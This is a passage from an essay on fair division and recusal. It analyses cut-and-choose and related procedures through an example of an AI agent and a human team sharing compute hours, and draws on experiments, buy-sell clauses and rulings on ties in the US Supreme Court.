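The team has no reason for envy in either case, but *Truthful Fair Division* (2010) mentions the feeling that something has gone wrong. It calls cut-and-choose "in some sense truthful" because the players can be sure of half without trusting each other. But if the cutter knows the chooser's preferences, the chooser may feel that the dealings were not completely fair.

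An agent could learn the team's values from how the team describes its task when it asks for hours. If the two divide the machines every month, the agent might also infer those values from the team's past choices. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018) cites a 2012 study by Delgosha and Gohari of how a cutter can exploit such knowledge over repeated divisions. It also cites later work on procedures that give a cautious cutter nothing to gain from past interactions.

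The team may respond by hiding its values, as *Truthful Fair Division* also notes. If it convinces the agent that the fast hours are worth 75 points to the team and the slow hours 25, the agent will keep two thirds of the fast hours and offer the rest with all the slow hours, expecting the team to be just indifferent. The offered pile is actually worth 73.3 points to the team, while the agent's task gets only 53.3. The agent's false belief has moved almost the whole gain back to the team.

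The clever cut is also risky in a way that the honest cut isn't. If the agent has misjudged the team and the team takes the pile with the fast hours, the agent's task is left with 16.7 points, far below the 50 it could have made sure of. (A cutter who can only guess at the chooser's values has a harder problem, which comes up in the next section.)

### Ordering goods by ratio

One can find the agent's best cut by trial and error when there are only two kinds of hour, but there is a general rule that also works for more goods. The cutter divides its own value for each good by the chooser's value for it and ranks the goods by this ratio. Starting from the lowest ratio, it adds goods to the chooser's pile until that pile is worth half of the pool to the chooser, and it keeps the rest. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe this rule for a cutter who knows the chooser's values, and credit earlier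 statements of it to H. P. Young and to Brânzei and colleagues.

In the compute case, the ratio is 80/40 = 2 for fast hours and 20/60 = ⅓ for slow hours. Giving the team one point's worth of slow hours takes a third of a point from the agent's task, while one point's worth of fast hours takes two points. The agent therefore gives the team slow hours rather than fast ones.

The same comparison proves the rule. If the cutter's pile contains some of a low-ratio good and the chooser's pile contains some of a high-ratio good, the cutter can swap amounts worth one point each to the chooser. The chooser is as well off as before, so it will still take the same pile, but the cutter has gained. If the goods are slow and fast hours, the agent's task loses a third of a point and gains two. The cutter can keep making such swaps until the piles are in ratio order. The dividing line usually falls inside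 a single good, so that is the only one the cutter has to split.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser's *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (1973) gives an example with five goods and two people, A and B. B's values for the goods add up to 140, so B has to receive half of that, 70.

| Good | A's value | B's value | Ratio | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | B |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 | B |
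| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2 | Two thirds to A, one third to B |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | A |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4 | A |

B gets 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 points, exactly half of B's total. A gets 40 + 100 + 40 = 180 out of 250, or 72%. (Weinstein and Zeckhauser allocate good 2 by a lottery in which A has a two-thirds chance, which gives the same average.)

Their problem, which doesn't involve a cutter, is to make A as well off as possible while B receives "some particular fraction" of B's total valuation. They mention that people traditionally call the version with a half "the fair division problem". Someone has to choose that fraction before the calculation starts. If the team had to receive 70 points instead of 50, the same ratio rule would give it all the slow hours and a quarter of the fast ones, and the agent's task would get 60. An agent that cuts two piles and lets the team choose one solves the problem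 with the fraction set at a half, although nobody has told it to use that number.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser also interpret the ratio at the dividing line as a price, meaning the number of points A loses for each additional point B gains. In the compute case, when the team goes from 50 points to 60, the agent's task loses only 3.3 points, because the agent can give up slow hours. When the team goes from 60 to 70, the task loses 20 points, because no slow hours are left. The agent's task would therefore lose a lot if the agent restored what the team had before, and divide-and-choose does not require the agent to do so.

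### Two reference points inside one procedure

The team held 70 points' worth of hours before the agent cut and has 50 after the informed cut. It would also have 50 if the agent had simply halved everything, so the loss doesn't depend on the agent's skill. The team loses 20 points either way because the procedure guarantees a party half of the pool, however much of it that party already had. If the team had previously held 95% of the hours, its guarantee would still be 50 points.

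The informed cut also shows how little the guarantee restricts the cutter. The agent's task gets 83.3 points, which is 53.3 more than under the status quo, 33.3 more than under an equal split and 3.3 more than under the division with the largest total. The cut is self-favouring by all three reference allocations in the first table of the compute case, yet it is envy-free and the agent has broken no rule. Whether the chooser has reason for envy and whether the cutter has favoured itself are therefore separate tests.

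The equal split explains the team's floor. Whether the agent's task gets 50 points or 83.3 depends on whose values the agent uses to make the piles equal. If it uses its own, it receives exactly half and the team can receive more. The agent receives more than half if it uses the team's values, which leaves the team with exactly half.

Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents*, study goods that lie along a line, such as land or broadcasting time, when each party gets one unbroken piece. Each party has a single *balanced cut*, the point at which it values the left and right pieces equally. Bhattacharya and Khare prove that a division is both envy-free and efficient exactly when it is made between the two balanced cuts and the left piece goes to the party whose balanced cut is further left.

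In the compute case, the hours can be arranged along a line, with all the fast hours on the left and all the slow hours on the right. The agent's balanced cut, which is the honest cut, comes after five eighths of the fast hours. The team's, which is the informed cut, comes after all the fast hours and a sixth of the slow ones. A range of divisions lies between them.

| Where the cut falls | Agent's task | Team's task | A reason for cutting there |
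|---|---|---|---|
| After 5/8 of the fast hours | 50 | 75 | Piles equal by the agent's values |
| After 3/4 of the fast hours | 60 | 70 | Team keeps the value of its old holding |
| After 5/6 of the fast hours | 66.7 | 66.7 | Equal points for each task |
| After all the fast hours | 80 | 60 | Largest total |
| After all the fast hours and 1/6 of the slow | 83.3 | 50 | Piles equal by the team's values |

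Every row is envy-free and efficient, so neither property is a basis for choosing between them. Choosing a middle row requires a reason from outside the procedure. A measure like the one in the seabed treaty could also put the cut somewhere in the middle. If the fast hours and the slow hours would sell for the same total price, a cut into piles of equal market value could separate the fast hours from the slow ones, and the agent's task would get 80 points.

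If both parties reported their balanced cuts and the rule cut somewhere in between, they would share the gain, but each would have a reason to lie. For example, if the rule cut halfway between the two reported points, the agent could move the cut to the right, and get more hours, by reporting a point closer to the team's. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no party can gain by misreporting its values. Bhattacharya and Khare prove that once the possible preferences include three or more different balanced cuts, no rule is strategy-proof, envy-free and efficient. If there are exactly two possible balanced cuts, the only rules with all three properties are the two versions of divide-and-choose in which one named party cuts at its own balanced cut. These rules give the cutter exactly half and leave any gain to the chooser.

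So there is a good technical reason to let one party's valuation define the equal cut instead of compromising between the two. But the theorem doesn't determine whose valuation to use. When both parties have the same balanced cut, the choice doesn't matter, because there is no gain to share and each gets half. The more their tastes differ, the more there is to gain, and the more the choice affects what each party gets. People using the procedure may never notice that they are making this choice.

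### What envy-freeness assumes

A serious defence of divide-and-choose against all this is that each party evaluates fairness by its own preferences. *Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014) notes that the parties therefore "don't have to agree on what is valuable". In the compute case, the team needn't persuade anyone that slow hours matter, and the agent needn't justify wanting fast ones. Each can check for itself whether it would rather have the other's pile.

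The test for envy avoids the previous section's difficulty with units because it never compares one party's welfare with the other's. It also doesn't specify an ideal bundle, so the agent can end up with only fast hours and the team with mostly slow ones, as long as neither would rather swap.

A defender can therefore answer the complaint about the informed cut by pointing out that the agent's 83.3 points and the team's 50 are on separate scales, so the difference between them means nothing without a common one. The team freely chose its pile and has half of the pool by its own measure. On this view, the agent has found a use for hours that the team didn't much want, and it is unclear why the team should share the benefit. I think this is a good answer to the charge that the team was cheated of something it was promised, but it leaves open whether the team was promised enough.

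The defence also has a drawback, because a test that specifies no ideal bundle will accept some poor ones, such as Dworkin's eggs and claret. *The Market, Preferences, and Equality* (1994), a critique of Dworkin, gives an example with 99 apples, 99 oranges and three people. One likes both fruits equally, another likes only apples and the third likes only oranges. Giving each person 33 of each fruit passes the test but favours the person who likes both. Giving 66 apples to the apple-lover, 66 oranges to the orange-lover and 33 of each to the person who likes both is also envy-free. Two of them then get twice as much of what they like and the other is exactly as well off, but the envy test gives an observer no reason to prefer this division.

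Envy-freeness tests fairness by asking whether either party would rather have the other's share, which makes sense if neither has a claim to the better share. In the compute case, the status quo fails this test because the agent's task has 30% of each kind of hour and would do better with the team's 70%. It fails whether the team paid for its hours, booked them months ago or took them without asking. If each kind of hour were worth the same to both tasks, no envy-free division could give the team more than 50 points, however strong its claim to 70. In the actual case an envy-free division can give the team 70, as the table shows, but only because the hours happen to be worth different amounts to the two tasks.

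Each party therefore judges fairness by its own preferences only in a limited sense. The team's values determine what each pile is worth to it, but not whether it should be satisfied with half. A team that believes it is owed 70% will regard a 50-point pile as less than its fair share, even though the points accurately reflect what the pile is worth to it. To respect that claim, the two sides would need the ten-pile variant from the previous section.

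Theories of justice disagree about this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* sorts liberal theories by whether they treat people's preferences, abilities and holdings of land as morally arbitrary. Divide-and-choose lets preferences affect who gets what, but gives holdings no weight once they are in the pool. Someone who already thinks the team's 70% was an accident of history can easily accept this, but someone who thinks the team acquired its hours fairly will object to pooling them at all. Showing that the result is free of envy gives that person no new reason to agree.

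## Deciding who cuts and who chooses

Divide-and-choose guarantees each party at least half, but how much more a party gets depends on its role and on what the cutter knows. In the compute case, an honest cut by the agent gives the gain to the team, while an informed cut lets the agent keep it. The reverse is true when the team cuts.

| Who cuts | Whose values make the piles equal | Agent's task | Team's task |
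|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent's | 50 | 75 |
| Agent | Team's | 83.3 | 50 |
| Team | Team's | 83.3 | 50 |
| Team | Agent's | 50 | 75 |

The table assumes that the cutter wastes nothing and that ties are resolved in the cutter's favor. Both sides want to cut if each knows the other's values, and to choose if neither does. Whoever assigns the roles therefore gives either 33.3 points to the agent's task or 25 to the team's, on top of the 50 that each can secure. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser quote the economists Nicolò and Yu, who remark that divide-and-choose produces no envy over the piles, but that "the chooser envies the role of the divider".

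### When the cutter can only guess

That remark applies to a cutter who knows the chooser's values. Most real cutters can only guess at those values, and Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser modeled this case. Each party's value for each good comes from a probability distribution that both parties know, but only that party sees the actual value. The cutter decides what fraction of each good goes into each pile, and the chooser takes the pile it values more.

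Let *T* be the cutter's value for the whole pool, and let *D* be the difference between its values for the two piles. The pile it hopes to keep is then worth (*T* + *D*)/2 to it, and the other is worth (*T* − *D*)/2. If the chooser takes the cutter's preferred pile with probability *P*, the cutter can expect

*T*/2 + (½ − *P*)*D*.

In the agent's informed cut, *D* is 66.7 points. If the agent is certain about the team's values, *P* is zero and the formula gives 83.3. The agent's expected score falls to 66.7 if there is a one-in-four chance that the team will take the fast hours, and to 50 if the chance is even, which is the same as it would get by halving everything.

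The cutter wants *D* to be large and *P* to be small, but a more lopsided cut usually raises both. An informed cutter can manage this tradeoff by splitting at most one good, while a cutter who is guessing often does better to spread several goods over both piles. Suppose the chooser is equally likely to value each of two goods at 0 or 1. If the cutter puts one good in each pile, there is a 25% chance that they make the cutter's preferred pile more attractive to the chooser. If the cutter puts half of each good in each pile, they can't affect the choice. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser compare this to an investor who diversifies, except that the cutter is reducing the risk that the chooser will take the pile the cutter wants.

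In one example, the cutter values five goods at about 10 each and a sixth at 15, and expects the chooser to value each of the six at about 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The best cut puts all of the favourite good in the pile the cutter wants and splits each of the other five, mostly into the other pile. The chooser then takes the cutter's preferred pile only 7.8% of the time. As the cutter's uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the splits disappear one by one. A risk-averse cutter spreads the goods more evenly. In another example, with four goods, it has a 4.2% chance of losing its preferred pile, compared with 29.9% for a risk-neutral cutter.

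When the cutter is uncertain of the chooser's values, sorting goods by ratio may not give the best cut. In an example with three goods, the best cut keeps a smaller fraction of the good with the second-highest ratio than of the good with the lowest. The chooser is likely to value the first of these goods so highly that the cutter would have to give up too much of the other to keep more of it. For many common distributions, including normal and uniform ones, the cutter can expect more than half only if the ratio of its own value to the chooser's expected value differs between goods. In these cases, an agent that expects the team to value the goods in the same proportions as it does can't expect more than half, however it cuts.

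Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser then ask which role is better before anyone knows their own values. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the chooser does better when there are two goods and the cutter does better when there are enough goods. The table gives their figures for values equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A good is worth 0.5 on average, so half the pool is worth an average of 0.25 per good.

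| Number of goods | Cutter's expected value per good | Chooser's expected value per good |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.264 | 0.381 |
| Very many | 0.375 | 0.25 |

With two goods, the cutter keeps most of its favourite and leaves the chooser the rest, plus all of the other good. A chooser with the opposite taste gets everything it likes best and some of the other good too. With 100 goods, the cutter typically puts its 45 favourites in one pile and the remaining 55 in the other. The chooser's likes and dislikes largely average out over so many goods, so it takes the larger pile about 96% of the time. As the number of goods grows, the cutter ends up with the half it likes best, and the chooser gets a half that is random by its own values.

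In a simulation with normally distributed values, the advantage passed from the chooser to the cutter at about 15 goods. The compute case has only two kinds of hour, which suggests that an agent with no information about the team should prefer to choose. The comparison is loose, because the model draws the value of each good independently, while a fixed total of 100 points means that a task with a high value for fast hours must have a low value for slow ones. The agent could make cutting the better role by reading the job description to learn what the team values, but not by listing the fast hours as 50 separate lots, since a team that wants one fast hour wants the others as well.

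### Tossing a coin or selling the role

A cut after five sixths of the fast hours would give both tasks 66.7 points for certain. If both sides know each other's values, tossing a coin for the roles, the obvious remedy, is no better on average for the agent's task and about four points worse for the team's. The agent's task gets 83.3 points or 50, an average of 66.7, and the team's gets 50 or 75, an average of 62.5.

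The reference point here is an equal chance of each role, which makes sense if the parties have equal claims. A team with a 70% claim might ask for a weighted coin that lets it cut 70% of the time, but its task would average only 67.5 points. To average 70, the team would have to cut 80% of the time.

A fair coin also doesn't correct for unequal knowledge. If the agent knows the team's values but the team doesn't know the agent's, the team gets 50 points whoever wins the toss, and any gain goes to the agent. If the agent wins, it uses what it knows to cut the piles so that the team gets 50. If the team wins, it can guarantee itself 50 only by cutting two piles it values equally, and the agent takes whichever is better for its own task.

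Another remedy is to sell the role of cutter. The economist Vincent Crawford studied versions of divide-and-choose in which the parties bid for it. In the compute case, suppose that both sides know each other's values, that each has credits worth one point apiece to either task, and that the winner pays the loser. The agent values cutting 33.3 points more than choosing, so at a price of 16.7 credits it would be equally happy to win and pay or to lose and be paid. The team reaches that point at 12.5 credits. If the team drops out there, the agent pays it 12.5 credits and ends with the equivalent of 70.8 points, and the team ends with 62.5.

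The bidding is fair only if people accept the credits each side starts with, just as Dworkin's auction depends on equal clamshells. If the agent has only five credits, the team can win by bidding slightly more, and the agent's side ends with about 55 points and the team's with about 70. The result also depends on who receives the payment. If it goes to the owner of the machines, the agent will bid up to 33.3 credits and the team up to 25, so the agent wins at 25 and ends with 58.3 points, while the team has 50.

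There is little experimental evidence on such auctions. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* mentions a 2006 study by Bassi, who found that Crawford's negotiation procedures led even selfish players to act fairly. However, the players all valued what they were dividing in the same way, so the study did not involve differences in taste.

### Letting both parties cut

The parties can also do without separate roles. In *symmetric cut-and-choose*, each party marks the point that divides the pool in half by its own values. The cut falls midway between the marks, and each party gets the side with its own mark. If both are honest, each gets half the pool by its own values, plus part of the stretch between the marks.

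With the fast hours on the left of the line and the slow ones on the right, the agent's mark is the honest cut and the team's is the informed cut. With equal numbers of fast and slow hours, the midpoint gives the agent's task 71.7 points and the team's 64.2. If there are three times as many slow hours as fast ones, and the points for each kind stay the same, the midpoint moves to the right and gives the agent's task 80.4 points and the team's 58.8.

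This happens because "midway" means midway in hours, so the reference point divides the disputed stretch into equal physical lengths, even though the parties might not care about length. The order of the hours also matters. If fast and slow hours are evenly mixed along the line, both marks fall in the centre and each task gets 50.

The *surplus procedure*, which Steven Brams, Michael Jones and Christian Klamler devised in 2006, divides the surplus, the stretch between the two parties' halfway points, by value instead of length. Each party privately tells a referee how it values the line. The referee gives each party its own half, then divides the surplus so that both get the same proportion of it by their own values. In the compute case, the surplus is worth 33.3 points to the agent's task and 25 to the team's. A cut after seven eighths of the fast hours gives the agent's task 20 of its 33.3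 points and the team's 15 of its 25, which is 60% for each. With the 50 points each gets from its own half, the totals are 70 and 65.

Equal proportions and equal gains are both reasonable standards. If each task gained 16.7 points over its half, both would have 66.7. The surplus procedure gives the agent more because the surplus is worth more to its task, but that could just as well be a reason to give the agent a smaller part of the surplus.

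The inventors call the surplus procedure strategy-proof, but they use the term in a weaker sense than Bhattacharya and Khare do. Roughly, they mean that a party can't be sure of gaining by lying if it knows nothing about the other's values, though it may well gain if it does know them.

| Remedy | Agent's task | Team's task | What the remedy makes equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 66.7 on average | 62.5 on average | Chance of each role |
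| Auction, with the winner paying the loser | 70.8 | 62.5 | Credits to bid with |
| Symmetric cut, with equal numbers of fast and slow hours | 71.7 | 64.2 | Length of the disputed stretch |
| Surplus procedure | 70 | 65 | Proportion of the surplus |

The results are fairly close, and each remedy is a plausible way to share the gain from cutting. But they all start by giving each side half, and none restores the 70 points the team had before. Any of them helps if the objection is that the agent was lucky to be the cutter, but they help much less if the team objects to pooling its hours.

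### Buy-sell clauses

Under a common type of buy-sell clause, one business partner names a price for a half share in the firm, and the other must either buy or sell at that price.

Suppose Ana and Ben each own half of a firm, and a half share is worth £600,000 to Ana and £400,000 to Ben. If Ana knows this, she names a price just above £400,000, Ben sells, and she gains almost £200,000. If she knows nothing about Ben's valuation, she can protect herself by naming £600,000, and then Ben sells and gains £200,000. If Ben names the price and knows Ana's valuation, he names just under £600,000, and she buys. As before, Ana's £600,000 price is an honest cut and the other two prices are informed cuts, but one of the piles now contains money.

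Wealth matters in a buy-sell clause because the chooser needs money to buy. Suppose Ana names £250,000 for a half share that is worth £400,000 to Ben. Ben would like to buy, but if he can raise only £200,000, he has to sell for £150,000 less than his share is worth to him. In ordinary divide-and-choose, the chooser can always take the better pile. A buy-sell clause gives the same protection only to a partner who can afford to buy, so its reference point includes equal access to cash. Ana is also taking a risk, because if Ben finds a lender, she has to sell him her own half for £350,000 less than she thinks it is worth. A longer deadline for raising the money would give Ben more protection.

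The clause may also leave open who cuts. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser explain that either partner can typically trigger it after a set number of years, and that whoever does so becomes the cutter and may refuse any change to the terms. They conclude that cutting becomes more attractive as either partner learns more about the other's preferences, since a partner who waits may have to choose between piles made by a well-informed cutter. The partner who runs the business day to day may therefore have an advantage even if both have plenty of money.

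Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser compare these clauses with take-it-or-leave-it offers, such as a job offer from a university. A person who refuses an offer keeps the status quo, while a chooser who rejects one pile gets the other. In the compute case, if the agent had to make the team an offer, with present holdings as the alternative, it would need to give the team 70 points and could keep only 60. When the agent cuts and the team chooses, the agent can keep 83.3 points, because the team can't fall back on its present holdings.

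### How people cut in the laboratory

In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi tested several of these procedures in two experiments. The "cake" was a line on a screen. Some stretches were worth points to a subject and others were worth nothing, and the whole line was worth 120 points to each party. Subjects divided each cake seven times with the same opponents, whose values they learned only for the last two rounds. In one experiment, 133 subjects unknowingly played against computer programs that always cut and chose honestly. In the other, 114 subjects played against each other.

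The researchers counted subjects as manipulating when their first cut or choice in a round didn't reflect their true values. Across all the procedures, including some for three or four parties, the rate of manipulation ranged from 40% to 85%. Manipulation became more common in later rounds. The researchers had advised subjects to cut honestly, but had also told them that another strategy might earn more, and had chosen values that made successful manipulation profitable. The rates may be lower where people have less to gain by manipulating.

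Cutters who faced the programs in ordinary divide-and-choose gained by manipulating. Honest cutters earned 60 points, exactly half, while strategic ones averaged 86. Manipulation lowered scores in the symmetric version, where strategic subjects averaged 80 points and honest ones 90. The researchers also recorded how often a subject valued the other party's piece above their own.

| Procedure | Envy against programs | Envy against other people |
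|---|---|---|
| One party cuts and the other chooses | 7% | 4% |
| Both mark a half and the cut falls midway | 18% | 24% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. Every subject who faced a program was a cutter, whereas half of those who played ordinary divide-and-choose with other people were choosers, who could avoid envy by taking the better piece. But the symmetric version produced more envy in both experiments, even though it treats the parties alike.

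A likely reason is that both parties can now harm themselves by marking the wrong place. In the compute case with equal numbers of fast and slow hours, the agent gains by moving its mark towards the team's. But if it goes slightly past the team's mark, it gets the other side of the cut, which leaves its task with about 16 points. Kyropoulou and her colleagues found that many subjects kept following a rule that had worked before, such as cutting a little further to the right, even when the best manipulation was in the other direction.

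Cutters also made mistakes in the ordinary version. If a cutter sees the chooser take the right-hand piece, cutting further to the left next time can only make the cutter's own piece smaller. Only 24% of cutters in the first experiment and 30% in the second avoided every error of this kind. The model of an informed cutter who takes everything above the chooser's half therefore shows the most a cutter could gain, and many people gain much less.

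In another experiment, reported in *The Limitations of Fair Division*, Schneider and Krämer showed subjects how a partner valued a pen, a lighter and a mug, and asked 40 of them to divide these goods and some money into two portions. The partner was fictitious, so nobody could feel cheated. By the researchers' measure, none of the 40 divisions gave both sides at least half. Yet the cutters kept only about 53% of the total on average, with the objects counted at shop prices. They didn't know how much the partner valued money compared with the objects, so an extreme division would have been risky.

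Subjects seem to like procedures that protect them from envy. In an earlier version of *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, over 80% of the 131 subjects who played against the programs regarded the envy-free procedures, including both versions of cut-and-choose, as fair. Fewer than half said the same of procedures that guaranteed only a proportional share.

### Whether people object to the roles themselves

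Someone might dislike being the chooser even if both roles led to the same result. Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019), in *Purely Procedural Preferences*, tested whether people care about the procedure itself by asking 352 students to compare ways of sharing €6. In each, a proposer offered the other person, the responder, either half the money or 90% of it. The procedures differed in how much power the responder had. In a dictator game, the responder had no say and the proposal took effect. In a yes-no game, the responder accepted or rejected the proposal without seeing it, and in an ultimatum game the responder saw it first. A rejection in either game left both people with nothing.

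Each student made decisions in both roles for two of the games, then said which game they preferred and whether they would pay 15 cents to make it more likely. The researchers focused on 140 students who acted the same way in both games and expected others to do so too. These students expected the same payments from either game, so they had no financial reason to prefer one. Even so, 59% stated a preference and 21% were willing to pay for it.

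The students' preferences didn't all favour equal power. Among those who compared the yes-no game with the ultimatum game, 34% preferred the yes-no game, which gives each person two strategies, and 21% preferred the ultimatum game, which gives the responder four. But when the choice was between the dictator game and the ultimatum game, 58% preferred the dictator game and 7% the ultimatum game. Some said the dictator game was more efficient because nobody could reject a proposal and destroy the money. Students who relied more on equal rights in a separate test of moral judgement were more likely to pick either the yes-no game or the ultimatum game rather than leave that choice to chance.

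Divide-and-choose, which Chlaß and colleagues didn't study, also gives the parties unequal roles. The cutter can divide the pool in countless ways, while the chooser picks one of two piles. A coin toss gives both parties the same chance of being the cutter, but only one of them gets that role. People who care about equal rights in the procedure itself might therefore prefer the symmetric version, in which both make the same kind of mark, even though it produced more envy in the cake-cutting experiments.

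## Recusal: the default and the stand-in

Arguments about who cuts and who chooses arise because both parties take part. Recusal removes the interested party, so the result depends on what replaces it. A *stand-in* (a person, body or model) may decide in its place. There may also be a *default*, the outcome when nobody decides or the deciders disagree.

A recusal has four steps. Someone decides that a party has a conflict of interest, and that party steps aside, wholly or in part. A stand-in takes over if one is available. If none is, or if several stand-ins can't agree, the default takes effect. People argue most about the first step, but the last two often have more effect on who gets what.

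### Deciding who has a conflict

The first step needs a rule about how large a stake is too large. Owning a single share in a company is enough to keep a US Supreme Court Justice out of that company's case, according to remarks by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg cited in *Recusals and the "Problem" of an Equally Divided Supreme Court* (Black and Epstein, 2005). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been more tolerant with the outside experts who advise it on medicines. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a 2006 study by researchers at the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that the rules then in force automatically excluded an expert who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company. The FDA could let anyone with a smaller investment take part.

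Each rule treats some level of interest as normal. In the compute case, the Court's rule would exclude the agent, every member of the team and perhaps an operator who earns a fee on fast hours. A more tolerant rule might let the operator decide.

A federal statute tells Justices to withdraw when their "impartiality might reasonably be questioned", but each Justice decides alone whether to do so. Thurgood Marshall stayed out of cases in which the NAACP, the civil-rights organization he had once represented, appeared as counsel. William Rehnquist sat in a 1972 challenge to the Army's domestic intelligence programme, although he had testified about the programme to the Senate as a government lawyer. *Deciding Not to Decide* (Hume, 2014) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts has defended leaving the choice to the individual. Roberts argued that if the Court reviewed these decisions, it could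 affect the outcome of a case by selecting which of its members heard it.

Stepping aside can be partial. At some meetings the FDA let experts with conflicts join the discussion but not vote. One expert withdrew from a committee because he had invented a competing product, then gave a presentation in the public part of the same meeting. An agent that steps aside may also keep some influence. If the agent wrote the description of its own task, the stand-in will probably adopt that description's claim that fast hours are worth 80 points.

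### After the agent steps aside

Suppose the agent withdraws completely and has no influence at all. The result still depends on which rule takes over.

| What happens next | Agent's task | Team's task |
|---|---|---|
| The present schedule continues | 30 | 70 |
| A standing rule splits the hours equally | 50 | 50 |
| A stand-in picks the largest total | 80 | 60 |
| The machines stand idle | 0 | 0 |
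| The team decides alone and takes everything | 0 | 100 |

The agent behaves the same way in every row, so nobody can accuse it of favouring itself. But a team that thinks it is owed 70 points is no better off under a standing rule of equal shares than when the agent itself made the equal split. In the last row, the agent's recusal leaves the other interested party in charge.

Several stand-ins still need a default. Suppose two people replace the agent, and one wants to keep the present schedule while the other wants an equal split. If changing the schedule takes a majority, their disagreement leaves the hours at 30 and 70. If the schedule lapses each month and the hours revert to equal shares unless a majority renews it, the same two votes give 50 and 50. Sunstein's objection to treating present holdings as the absence of a choice applies here, because somebody wrote the rule for ties.

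### What a tied court leaves in place

Courts have had to write such rules. The US Supreme Court has nine members and no substitutes, so one recusal leaves eight. If they split evenly, the lower court's decision stands and binds the parties but sets no precedent. The Court followed the same principle in 1792, when it divided three to three on a motion from the Attorney General and the motion failed.

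The same four-to-four vote therefore favors whichever side won in the lower court. In *Free v. Abbott Laboratories* (2000), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor withdrew because she owned stock in one of the parties, and the remaining justices tied. Appeals courts had disagreed about the question in the case, which was when a defendant may move a case into federal court, and they continued to disagree after the tie. A tie in *Warner-Lambert* after Chief Justice Roberts withdrew also left the lower court's ruling in force, as SCOTUSblog's *How Often Does A Recusal Result In An Equally Divided Court?* describes. For the parties, the reference point in a tie is whatever a few appeals judges decided earlier.

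When a case starts in the Supreme Court, a tie leaves no lower-court ruling to fall back on, and Black and Epstein note that the Court's practice has been inconsistent. In 1953 the Justices split four to four over whether to disbar the lawyer Abraham Isserman. The Court had ordered him to show why it should not disbar him, so the tie meant that he had failed and lost his right to practise there. The following year, the Court reversed this default by adopting a rule that disbarment needs a majority. It then set the order aside, although Isserman's conduct was the same.

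To find out how often recusal leads to a tie, Black and Epstein examined 6,815 cases that the Court decided after oral argument in its 1946 to 2003 terms. After excluding absences due to illness or to a Justice joining the Court too late to hear the argument, they found 599 cases in which one Justice withdrew and an even number remained. Only 49 of these, about 8%, ended in a tie, while 236 were unanimous. The rate of ties was higher under Chief Justice Rehnquist, from 1986 onwards, at 11 of 75, or about 15%.

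The researchers estimated from the frequency of one-vote majorities that there should have been about 114 ties. This estimate is too high, because removing a dissenter from a five-to-four decision leaves five to three. If absences fell at random, only five in nine such cases would tie, which lowers the expected number to about 63. The remaining gap may exist because Justices avoid withdrawing when they expect a close vote. Other Justices may also change their votes to prevent a tie. In 1959 Justice Felix Frankfurter joined an opinion although he thought the Court should have dismissed the case, explaining that voting to dismiss would have divided the Court evenly. At least one Justice, however, is said to have switched his vote to create a tie.

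Ties are therefore uncommon, though the 8% figure covers only cases from which Justices chose to withdraw. If they withdrew whenever the statute seemed to require it, the default might decide more cases.

*Supreme Stalemates*, by Willett, counts 33 American states whose highest courts use substitute judges in some way to prevent or break ties. The litigants then get a decision, but it depends on who the substitute is. *NAACP v. Button* (1963) shows how much a change of judges can matter, although it involved retirements, not recusals. Frankfurter had drafted a majority opinion upholding a Virginia law when a colleague retired, apparently leaving the Supreme Court tied. The Justices ordered a second argument, and Frankfurter retired before it took place. With two new members, the Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

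### When every judge has a stake

Sometimes every possible replacement also has a conflict. In *United States v. Will* (1980), a group of federal judges challenged laws by which Congress had cancelled or reduced pay rises for senior officials, including judges. Every federal judge who might hear the case stood to gain or lose from the outcome. The Supreme Court decided it anyway under the *rule of necessity*, which lets a judge with an interest in a case hear it when no disinterested judge is available. The Court traced the rule to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge a case in which he was a party because there was no way to appoint anyone else.

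If every judge had stepped aside, the laws would have stayed in force and the challengers would have lost without a hearing. The rule of necessity overrides that default because people are entitled to a decision, even from an interested judge. Applying the rule also means accepting that recusal here would not have been neutral between Congress and the judges.

The judges then faced a baseline problem of their own. The Constitution forbids Congress to reduce a judge's pay while the judge is in office. Cancelling a rise leaves the judge's actual pay the same, so it is a reduction only when compared with the promised salary. The Court held that Congress could cancel a rise before it took effect but not afterwards, so the challengers won for two of the four years in dispute and lost for the other two. This mixed result doesn't prove that the Justices were impartial, because it can't establish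 that a neutral court would have given the challengers no more than half.

The compute case has the same problem if everyone with access to the scheduler has a task in the queue. The rule of necessity would then let the agent decide, and the team would again have to ask which reference allocation the agent's choice should match.

### Whether excluding interested members changes the votes

Recusal may seem less important if people with a conflict of interest would have voted like everybody else. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* tested whether they do, using transcripts of 221 FDA advisory meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one committee member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, but recusals occurred in only about 1% of committee members' appearances.

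The researchers found 76 meetings with a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific product. They recounted the votes without anyone who had a conflict involving the product's maker or a competitor. The margin became less favourable to the product at 31 meetings, became more favourable at 8 and stayed the same at 4. The other meetings had no conflicts to remove. The recount did not change which side won at any meeting.

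In 2005, outside the study period, the committee considered three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% among members without conflicts. Without the first group's votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. So although the 76 meetings show that exclusion usually makes no difference to the outcome, it sometimes can.

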